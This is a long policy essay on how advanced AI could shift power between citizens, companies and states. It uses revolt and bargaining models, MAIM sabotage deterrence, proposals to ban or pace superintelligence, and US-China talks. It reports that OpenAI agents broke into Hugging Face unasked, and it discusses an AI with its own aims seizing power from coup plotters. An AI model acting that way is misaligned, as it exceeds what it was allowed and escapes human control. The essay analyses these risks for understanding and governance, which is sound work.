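Suppose the rich receive a share *r* of all income. Without a revolt or redistribution, the citizens receive the remaining 1 − *r*. A revolt would destroy a share µ of income and leave the citizens with 1 − µ. The citizens therefore gain from a revolt when the rich's share of income is larger than the share a revolt would destroy (*r* > µ).

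The numbers below are illustrative, and the economy produces 100 before any revolt.

| Situation | Rich's share | Share destroyed | Citizens' income now | Citizens' income after a revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Automated policing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 40 | 20 | No |
| Automated policing and automated work | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 20 | Yes |

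Automated policing makes a revolt so destructive that citizens are better off not revolting. But if automation also takes their jobs, they have much less to lose, and revolt becomes worthwhile again. The argument that AI will end people's leverage therefore holds only if enforcement improves faster than inequality grows.

The rich could also prevent a revolt by paying the citizens. When automation has cut the citizens' income to 10, raising it to 20 would remove the gain from revolt and leave the rich with 80. This is roughly the arrangement in Hadshar's story, in which state payments keep voters content while somebody else makes the important decisions.

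The assumption that every revolt succeeds is a poor fit for a future with robot armies, whose main effect would be to make revolts fail. Suppose that a failed revolt leaves the citizens with nothing. If they have 10 now and would have 20 after winning, they need better than even odds. If the rich take 99 per cent of income, so that the citizens have only 1, odds of one in twenty are enough. Desperate people will accept terrible odds, so a ruling group that gives them almost nothing has to be nearly certain of crushing them. (The model also treats the citizens as a single person. Real rebels have to trust one another, and surveillance makes that harder.)

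Some evidence suggests that enforcement is improving. Carvalho cites the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases reduce it. China also exports the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. But cameras only identify protesters, and police officers, who could refuse, still have to make the arrests. The argument also depends on enforcement improving faster than inequality grows, which these findings don't show.

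### Why a passing threat can win lasting rights

In the same model, frightened elites might give people the vote, even when giving them money would cost less, because the threat of revolt comes and goes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, observe that people have less to lose by revolting during a recession.

Suppose the rich have 60 of every 100 and the citizens have 40. In nine years out of ten, a revolt would destroy 80 per cent of the economy, so nobody attempts one. In the tenth year, a crisis lowers the loss to 40 per cent, and a revolt would give the citizens 60 a year from then on. The rich offer the citizens money to prevent one. Even if they gave away all 100 in every crisis year, the citizens would get only 40 in each of the other nine, an average of 46 a year, so patient citizens would refuse the offer and revolt.

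The rich could promise to be generous in the calm years too, but by then revolt would no longer be worthwhile, so they would have no reason to keep their word. This is the commitment problem again, now between classes. The vote solves it because citizens can use it every year without threatening anyone. If they vote themselves an income of 65, they do better than they would by revolting, and the rich keep 35 instead of losing everything. If the threat of revolt never went away, the vote would be less necessary, since the rich would have to pay every year.

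The timing of some reforms fits this account. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. But the timing doesn't prove that fear of revolt was the motive. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that British elites widened the vote partly because many of them wanted governments to spend more on public services and less on favours. If elites sometimes share power for reasons of their own, it matters less whether people can still threaten revolt.

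Those who want a settlement soon argue that AI permanently removes the threat of revolt, which used to come and go. In the example, citizens could at least collect 100 once a decade. If no further crisis will ever make revolt worthwhile, they get only what the rich choose to give them. Their last period of leverage therefore matters a great deal, and they should use it to secure rights and institutions, because promises of money would lapse. Carvalho adds that people will agree on fair rules more easily before they know who will win.

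But the model also gives a reason to doubt that such rights would last. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that democracy may not survive, because redistribution gives the rich a motive to mount a coup. They expect very unequal societies to have the most trouble keeping democracy. Citizens who could vote but could no longer strike, desert or revolt would have few ways to punish a government that ignored an election result, and a coup would be easier to attempt if it needed few accomplices.

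The most serious difficulty for this argument is that if rights depend on leverage, winning them just before the leverage disappears may only postpone their loss. A lasting settlement would have to leave citizens with something rulers still needed, or with some control over the machines.

### How long a lock-in could last

The case for acting early also assumes that people who lose power can never regain it. Qureshi raised Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as counterexamples, since both fell. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do any mental work could remove the usual causes of collapse. Regimes fall because leaders die, heirs change course, subordinates rebel or foreign armies invade. AI systems could store a regime's aims exactly, compare many copies to catch errors, and enforce the aims without ambitions of their own. If the regime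 also had no serious rival, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could last for millions of years, perhaps far longer.

The philosopher William MacAskill warned in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the values dominant when such AI arrives could persist in much the same way. In later work on persistence, he also considers weaker effects, in which decisions made this century permanently change which futures are likely without fixing every detail.

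Succession could still break a lock-in of power. Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, recalls Frederick the Great of Prussia, who favoured religious tolerance and abolished torture but left no structure to bind his successors. AI could preserve a dead king's instructions perfectly, but the king would still have to want his heirs bound, and the AI would need a rule for whom to obey if the heirs disagreed. A ruling group of ten people faces the problem of conflicting orders from its first day, since each member gains by quietly changing the instructions.

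Perfect obedience at home also does not protect a regime from a foreign state with better AI, so a very long lock-in probably requires either a single world power or a stable agreement among several.

The AI could also turn out to be flawed. Comparing copies catches copying errors but preserves any mistake in the original instructions. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. An AI with its own aims could then take power for itself, which would harm the dictator without returning power to the citizens.

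Still, lock-in would be worth taking precautions against even if it meant fifty years of inescapable dictatorship rather than a million. The longer estimates matter more when someone proposes a hurried and irreversible settlement to prevent lock-in, because a badly designed settlement could lock in its own mistakes. People need good grounds for thinking that the alternative is permanent too before they accept that risk.

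### Limits that bind the companies

Hall, a political economist who has worked on oversight at Meta, wants AI companies to accept limits before they have the power to escape them. He wrote after Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the model should behave and prohibits it from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Hall admires the document but calls it enlightened absolutism, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the rules and can change them at any time.

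He asks for self-enforcing limits, meaning ones that the powerful party has its own reasons to keep after the deal is made. The idea comes from an account of England after 1688, in which the Crown kept its bargain with Parliament because it needed Parliament's money.

As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to Anthropic's safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay the release of any model by 90 days while independent experts reviewed it, and employees could also trigger the delay by petition. Anthropic could make its promise conditional on OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepting similar limits, much as countries do in arms control.

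A delay of 90 days would give outsiders time to raise the alarm. But it applies only to releases, and a company could use a powerful model internally without releasing it, which is what someone planning a coup would do. Hall's board would have to detect such use through its access to deliberations.

The board would also depend on leverage that AI may remove. Today, a company that defied its board would risk losing its engineers, investors and computer suppliers. If AI took over the research, the engineers' threat to leave would matter much less. This supports Hall's insistence on acting early, but an early start would not by itself make the limits self-enforcing later.

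Hall suggests that a contract could give an outside body its powers, citing Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Allison Stanger, in her Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on AI's private constitution, uses the same board as a warning. The board eventually had more than $200 million in funding, yet in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting it. She argues that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. Hall says that the company must not be able to fire the enforcer or rewrite the contract alone, but the Meta episode suggests that these safeguards are not enough if the most important decisions lie outside the contract.

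### Rules that companies write by default

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, argues in The New Yorker's *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (2026) that Claude's constitution marks a transfer of public responsibility from constitutional government to private firms. In another essay, *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, she recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman was reading James Madison's notes on the American constitutional convention in 2016. Altman said then that he was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. The board was never created, and the executives still make the decisions.

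Part of this complaint is about language. Aziz Huq, a law professor whose remarks to Lepore appear in University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, says companies borrow words that suggest public accountability and use them where there is none, though he allows that the companies may be sincere. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, similarly warn that talk of a constitution can hide who shapes an AI's behaviour. Anthropic could meet both objections by choosing another word, but that would not change how much power it has.

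Stanger's complaint would remain, because the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and decides alone who may use it and how. A user who has spent months teaching one company's system about her work cannot take that history to a competitor. Stanger wants people to be able to move it, as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers.

Portability would restore a little of people's power to refuse, because a company would have to treat its users well to keep them. It works best while people have their own money and several good suppliers to choose from. It would do much less for someone in the future Hadshar describes, who lived on state payments and whose possible suppliers all belonged to the same small group.

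The companies' rules are not yet a decisive settlement. They govern what users can do from day to day, but Washington showed in June that it could override them overnight. The companies can also easily undo them, but Stanger worries that everyone else will find them harder to change as more of life comes to depend on the companies' systems.

She offers Taiwan as evidence that the public could write such rules instead. After fake investment advertisements flooded the island in 2024, the government used a text-message lottery to recruit a representative group of 447 citizens to discuss what online platforms should do. Support for forcing platforms to reveal their algorithms fell by 27.5 points as the group weighed the drawbacks, while nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government had put rules on fraudulent advertisements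 and deepfakes into law. The participants had no power over the platforms, but their government did, and it still needed their votes.

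## Whether rival states will agree, deter each other or fight

Taiwan's government could impose rules on online platforms because the platforms wanted to do business there. The United States and China don't have that kind of leverage over each other, and no court or police force has authority over both. If one of them seemed about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI, the other could negotiate, threaten to wreck its rival's AI project, or go to war while it still had a good chance of winning.

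### Why a sudden shift in power can defeat bargaining

War destroys things that both sides value, so some deal should nearly always be better for both than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a rising state can't credibly promise a declining one that it will keep to a deal once it is stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can rule out any deal, while a slow one leaves room to bargain.

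Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 today and another 1 tomorrow. They can divide it peacefully or fight, and whoever wins a war today keeps the prize in both periods. Fighting costs each side 0.1. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.1.

Fighting today gives the declining state a 0.7 chance of a prize worth 2, minus 0.1 for losses from fighting, for an expected value of 1.3. If it waits, the most its rival can give it today is all of today's prize, worth 1. A war tomorrow would be worth nothing to the declining state (0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0), so the rival would have no reason to give it anything more then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting, so it attacks.

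The war leaves the two states with 1.8 between them instead of 2. Both would be better off with a deal that gave the rising state 0.6 and its rival 1.4. But the rising state would have to hand over at least 0.4 of its rival's share tomorrow, when it could safely refuse.

If the declining state's chance falls only to 0.6, a war tomorrow would be worth 0.5 to it, and its rival would have to offer at least that much to avoid one. Peace can now be worth 1.5 to the declining state, so a deal exists. With these numbers, a deal stops being possible if its chance tomorrow falls below 0.4.

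| Chance of winning tomorrow | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting today | Best peaceful offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Deal |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Deal |

The last row matters for countries with nuclear weapons. If war is destructive enough, even a state that expects to lose nearly all its power would rather accept what it can get today. That makes a deliberate war between the United States and China over AI less likely than the first row suggests. The deterrent is much weaker against less destructive ways of stopping a rival.

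### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. In their view, a state that tried to build superintelligence alone would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so those rivals would disable the project before it was finished. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

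The numerical example shows why sabotage might appeal to a declining state. If sabotage kept the state's chance of winning at 0.7 tomorrow, the state could demand 0.6 then instead of nothing. Waiting would be worth up to 1.6, minus the cost of sabotage, compared with 1.3 for fighting today, so the state would do better to sabotage its rival than to attack if sabotage cost less than 0.3. Hacking a data centre would probably cost far less, since even a war costs only 0.1 in the example.

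Hendrycks and his co-authors describe increasingly drastic steps. A state would start by spying on the rival's project. It might then blackmail insiders into tampering with training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

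They think defence is nearly hopeless. Building data centres deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. A crash programme in the American desert would be visible to satellites, and they do not believe China would wait for it to succeed.

Under MAIM, nobody holds final authority, but each great power can block the others' most ambitious projects by sabotaging them. At first, states rely on spies to check compliance. The threat of sabotage might then persuade them to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could examine secret code and report only whether a site was building a forbidden model. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest that rivals could agree on joint off-switches. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give states time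 to make better arrangements.

The biggest difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no tidy technical solution. AI research speeds up gradually, without a distinct event like a missile launch. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is close to what MAIM is supposed to deter. Yet China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. A government that thought a rival had crossed its line would be unlikely to respond this way.

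Secrecy also makes it hard for a victim to tell sabotage from an accident. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, and Hendrycks and his co-authors count this as useful cover for a saboteur. But a company that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the problem and start again, without learning that anyone is trying to deter it. Or it may blame a foreign enemy for a genuine bug. Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side to make its readiness to attack widely known, which would help make the general threat clear but would not tell a victim whether a particular failure was an attack.

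Deterrence might also weaken as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could stop them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In the example, stopping the rival would again be about as damaging as a war. A state might hesitate to accept that damage, and its rival might gamble on that hesitation.

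### A ban on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to forbid building superintelligence. They argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people do not know how to make a superintelligence safe, so anyone who built one would probably kill everybody, including themselves. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft treaty, concludes that an agreement must cover the whole world, because a system built in any country would threaten everyone.

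If governments believed this, the bargaining problem would change. The example assumes that the rising state gains whatever the declining state loses. But if building superintelligence would kill both populations, the rising state would gain nothing by building it, and each side would want a ban even if it could win the race. A leader might instead think superintelligence would be deadly in foreign hands but manageable at home, and would then have a strong reason to sign a ban and then cheat.

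In June 2026, Andrea Miotti described in the online magazine Persuasion how an international ban on superintelligence could work. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. Member countries would prohibit superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone else who tried to build it. The member governments would therefore hold final authority jointly, though in practice it would rest mostly with those that control the supply of chips.

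Miotti thinks states could detect a violation because advanced AI needs so much industrial infrastructure. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, and most of the leading chip designs come from the American company Nvidia. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and analysts at the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. Under a typical ban, inspectors would count the chips and check that nobody was using them for a training run above an agreed size.

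Chips are much easier to monitor than research, though, and better algorithms let developers build the same system with less computing power. Suppose a forbidden system needs 1,000 times as much compute as the ban allows. If researchers halve the requirement every year, a permitted training run will be big enough in about ten years. Miotti concedes that monitoring could become impossible within a few years, and argues that this is a reason to act soon. But if he is right, a ban with a fixed limit would also stop working soon. Members would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into more efficient methods. Somebody would need the authority to make those decisions for all of them, over the objections of companies whose ordinary products had become illegal.

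Enforcement is also weakest against the countries that matter most. Sanctions might stop a small state but would be hard to use effectively against China or the United States. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect any agreement without the threat of force to fail, because armies want the dangerous abilities it would forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that force may be necessary and would have the treaty's members destroy an illegal data centre if its owners ignored their warnings. Their ban is therefore closer to MAIM than it first appears, since both could end with an attack on a data centre. The ban would at least set the limit in advance and give an accused state some way to prove its innocence before an attack.

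### Limits on the pace of progress

Many people inside the AI companies want something milder. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to develop the ability to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Their call to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" left the method undefined, according to the Center for American Progress.

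Amodei offered a method in September. He wanted to slow down for two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

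His plan has three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and OpenAI soon followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
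3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Evaluators would check compliance as resident examiners check a bank, a precedent Amodei cites. But Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Evaluators with partial access can still catch careless rule-breaking, but they would have a harder time finding a project that managers had decided to hide.

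The plan also starts with the companies setting their own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is producing a dangerous race but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the man who is currently winning. Amodei partly addressed this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he asks for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such legislation would give elected governments the final say over companies in their own countries. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

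On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model properly.

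Altman and Brockman suggest locating the thresholds with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure about the next word as someone choosing between ten equally likely words. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation to a model's IQ, and the company has published its own progress on the measure.

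A number that every company could report would be useful, because vague limits are easy to evade. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. Perplexity would only partly solve that problem. The score depends on which texts the testers choose and how the model divides them into pieces, so companies would have to agree on a common test. It is also a poor measure of what hundreds of copies of a model can do when they work together and have internet access, which was the danger at Hugging Face.

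Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce the limits. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. Someone has to rule when two companies disagree about whether a model has passed a threshold, but OpenAI's proposal does not set up an authority to do so.

Pacing AI development could reduce the risk of war between states. War becomes attractive to a state that expects to lose most of its power before it can bargain again. If both sides progress slowly enough, the declining state loses power in small steps, and the two can strike a new deal after each one. This works only if the declining state can see that its rival is going slowly, so pacing between states would depend heavily on inspection.

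Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. To Beijing, this can look like asking China to slow down while the Americans stay ahead. The state-run Global Times called his proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese observers were already suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares days before it urged the industry to slow down in June.

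Export controls widen the gap that makes a declining state nervous, and a country that has just lost access to chips has less reason to trust the people asking it to accept limits. The controls may well be good policy for other reasons, but Amodei's international step would probably need to offer China something in return, such as wider access to AI services.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

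The two governments have started with a much smaller proposal, that each notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made it when he met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. The American trade representative said that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion.

Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that week. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while Beijing kept the older name.

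Neither announcement defined an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious accidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks the governments would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

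Even a modest hotline could matter a good deal if MAIM is roughly right about how states behave. If an American AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network, the intrusion might look like the start of a sabotage campaign. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could now assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A hotline would let them talk, but the caller would still have to be believed, which would be easier if inspectors or shared records could support the explanation.

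Before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent said he expected their countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two leaders talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. At a summit of Pacific economies there the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

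On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a human who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds would still count as taking part, and neither country can easily check what happens in the other's command posts.

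This is far from a settlement, because nobody has final authority and either side can walk away after the next quarrel over tariffs or chips. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

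### If states doubt that the shift is coming

The danger in the bargaining example comes from a state that expects to lose power. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its odds of winning will fall to 0.1, and that otherwise they will stay at 0.7 and it can get 0.6 tomorrow. Waiting is then worth up to 1.3 on average, the same as fighting. If the state thinks the fall is less than 50% likely, it prefers the best peaceful offer to fighting.

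Doubt therefore makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also weakens the case for accepting burdensome limits. China has some reason to doubt. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the country is behind but still close enough to believe it can catch up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions the idea, common in Washington, that whoever first builds human-level AI wins a lasting advantage. If the benefits of AI come mainly from using it widely in factories and offices, being a year late may not matter much.

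American leaders talk as though they expect a decisive shift. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Bessent has warned that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins. But they expect America to win, so they have little reason to slow down. China, which might lose from such a shift, is sceptical that it will happen. That combination is fairly peaceful for now, but the peace could end abruptly if Beijing became convinced that Washington was right.

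A frightening accident or an unmistakable leap in AI ability might convince both governments at once that they want an agreement. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a president in that position who has to decide quickly what to do about China and self-improving AI, and does not have years to set up an agency that understands the problem. He would have to use whatever inspection methods already existed. IFP therefore recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement now, before either has decided it wants one.

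## The case that institutions will adapt step by step

Doubts that AI will shift power suddenly also apply within countries. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, which would give firms, professions and governments time to adjust. If they are right, the arguments for a forced settlement lose much of their urgency, because they mostly depend on power shifting faster than institutions can respond.

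### From the laboratory to the factory floor

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns a method into a product that does a particular job. Adoption, the slow stage, is when people and organisations change how they work to use the product well. A company can release a model worldwide in an afternoon, but a hospital needs much longer to work out which decisions to trust it with.

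The main precedent for step-by-step adaptation is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they also had to hire, train and manage workers differently. They could only learn how to do this by experimenting.

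Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes hospital software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly reflected the doctors' own judgment.

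Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. A model has little power until someone connects it to a bank account or a power station, and managers, insurers, courts and regulators can set conditions on that connection. Many safety researchers try to ensure that extremely powerful systems will share human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming that powerful, by giving each one only the access it needs, auditing it, and adding automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a stock market crash.

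Some later evidence fits their account. In September 2026, Narayanan observed that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet still need software engineers and release software only moderately faster. But the July break-in at Hugging Face fits the account badly, because OpenAI's agents did it during OpenAI's own testing, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had given the agents too much access, the kind of error their methods should prevent. Even so, only OpenAI could have prevented it, and no hospital board or court had a chance to object.

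They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. This omission matters here because the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing are both partly about military power. An army or a group plotting a coup doesn't have to wait for ordinary businesses to change how they work before using AI. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy in three years, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could quickly change who can defeat whom.

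### Resilience instead of restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI really is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted that it would affect jobs slowly, but thought its unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They conceded that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational change. Their case on safety therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

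They call this preparation resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep working. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could knock large shopping sites offline. Companies responded by paying people to report security flaws, building safer browsers and learning to fix faults faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Software that finds flaws at a scale no human could match has been free for years, and defenders have used it well because they know more about their own systems than an attacker can see. For biological weapons, these proponents of resilience recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

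The alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who may have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would fail because the methods are widely known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, restrictions on the leading companies delay the spread of powerful AI by only a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to control open-weight models too, and perhaps research. If a secret model then leaked, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defenses.

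The American government once feared that encryption software would help criminals, so it imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under an arms export law. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, if it burdens people who would not cause them, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. A few weeks after they wrote this, the government issued an overnight order against Anthropic's newest models that seems to have done all three.

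Proponents of resilience admit that it requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their defences, and that the American government is bad at organising this. Officials find it much easier to give orders to five companies. A country that rejects restrictions may therefore not get resilience in their place.

They acknowledge that some of the measures they favour would also make a superintelligence harder to control. They want more competition, including from open-weight models, and advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them, so releasing a very capable open-weight model fits poorly with a philosophy of small, reversible steps.

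### Why small steps suit poor knowledge

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and adjust it when they see the results. Textbooks told them to rank their values, list every option, predict all the consequences and choose the best, which Lindblom thought was impossible for any complicated problem.

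Adapting step by step requires much less knowledge than making a permanent settlement. A government choosing a permanent ruler for AI would need to know what AI will be able to do in 2040 and who could be trusted with it. A government deciding whether hospitals should report AI errors within 30 or 90 days needs to know only what the shorter deadline would cost and what it might catch. People can also agree on a step without agreeing on the reasons for it. Lindblom's example was the extension of old-age insurance in America. Liberals supported it because they wanted a larger welfare state, and conservatives because they hoped it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

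Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, made a related argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A reformer who rebuilds a whole society at once will make mistakes but won't be able to tell which changes caused them. Someone who reforms one institution at a time can learn from each change and reverse it if necessary. Popper also preferred to ask how people can organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule. Applied to AI, this would mean worrying less about whether a company or a government has the final say, and more about how everyone else could take that power away.

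The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through works only if existing policy is already fairly satisfactory, and if problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. AI may well change both. Lindblom later replied to critics that a rapid series of small steps can change a country more than an occasional grand reform. That answers the complaint that his method is timid, but it does not help if the results of one step arrive too late to guide the next.

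### One mistake under one regulator and under ten

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric systems, in which many overlapping authorities govern the same area. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge America's many small police departments into big ones. Ostrom and her colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods and found that small departments generally served residents at least as well as large ones, though large organisations had advantages in specialised work such as crime laboratories.

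A numerical example shows why several regulators might suit AI. Suppose a thousand hospitals want to use a sepsis tool with a hidden flaw, and any regulator has a 10 per cent chance of missing the flaw. One national regulator could decide for all the hospitals, or ten regional regulators could each decide independently for a hundred.

| | One regulator | Ten regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one licenses the tool | 10% | 65% |
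| Hospitals affected by one regulator's mistake | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that every hospital gets the tool | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Average number of hospitals affected at first | 100 | 100 |

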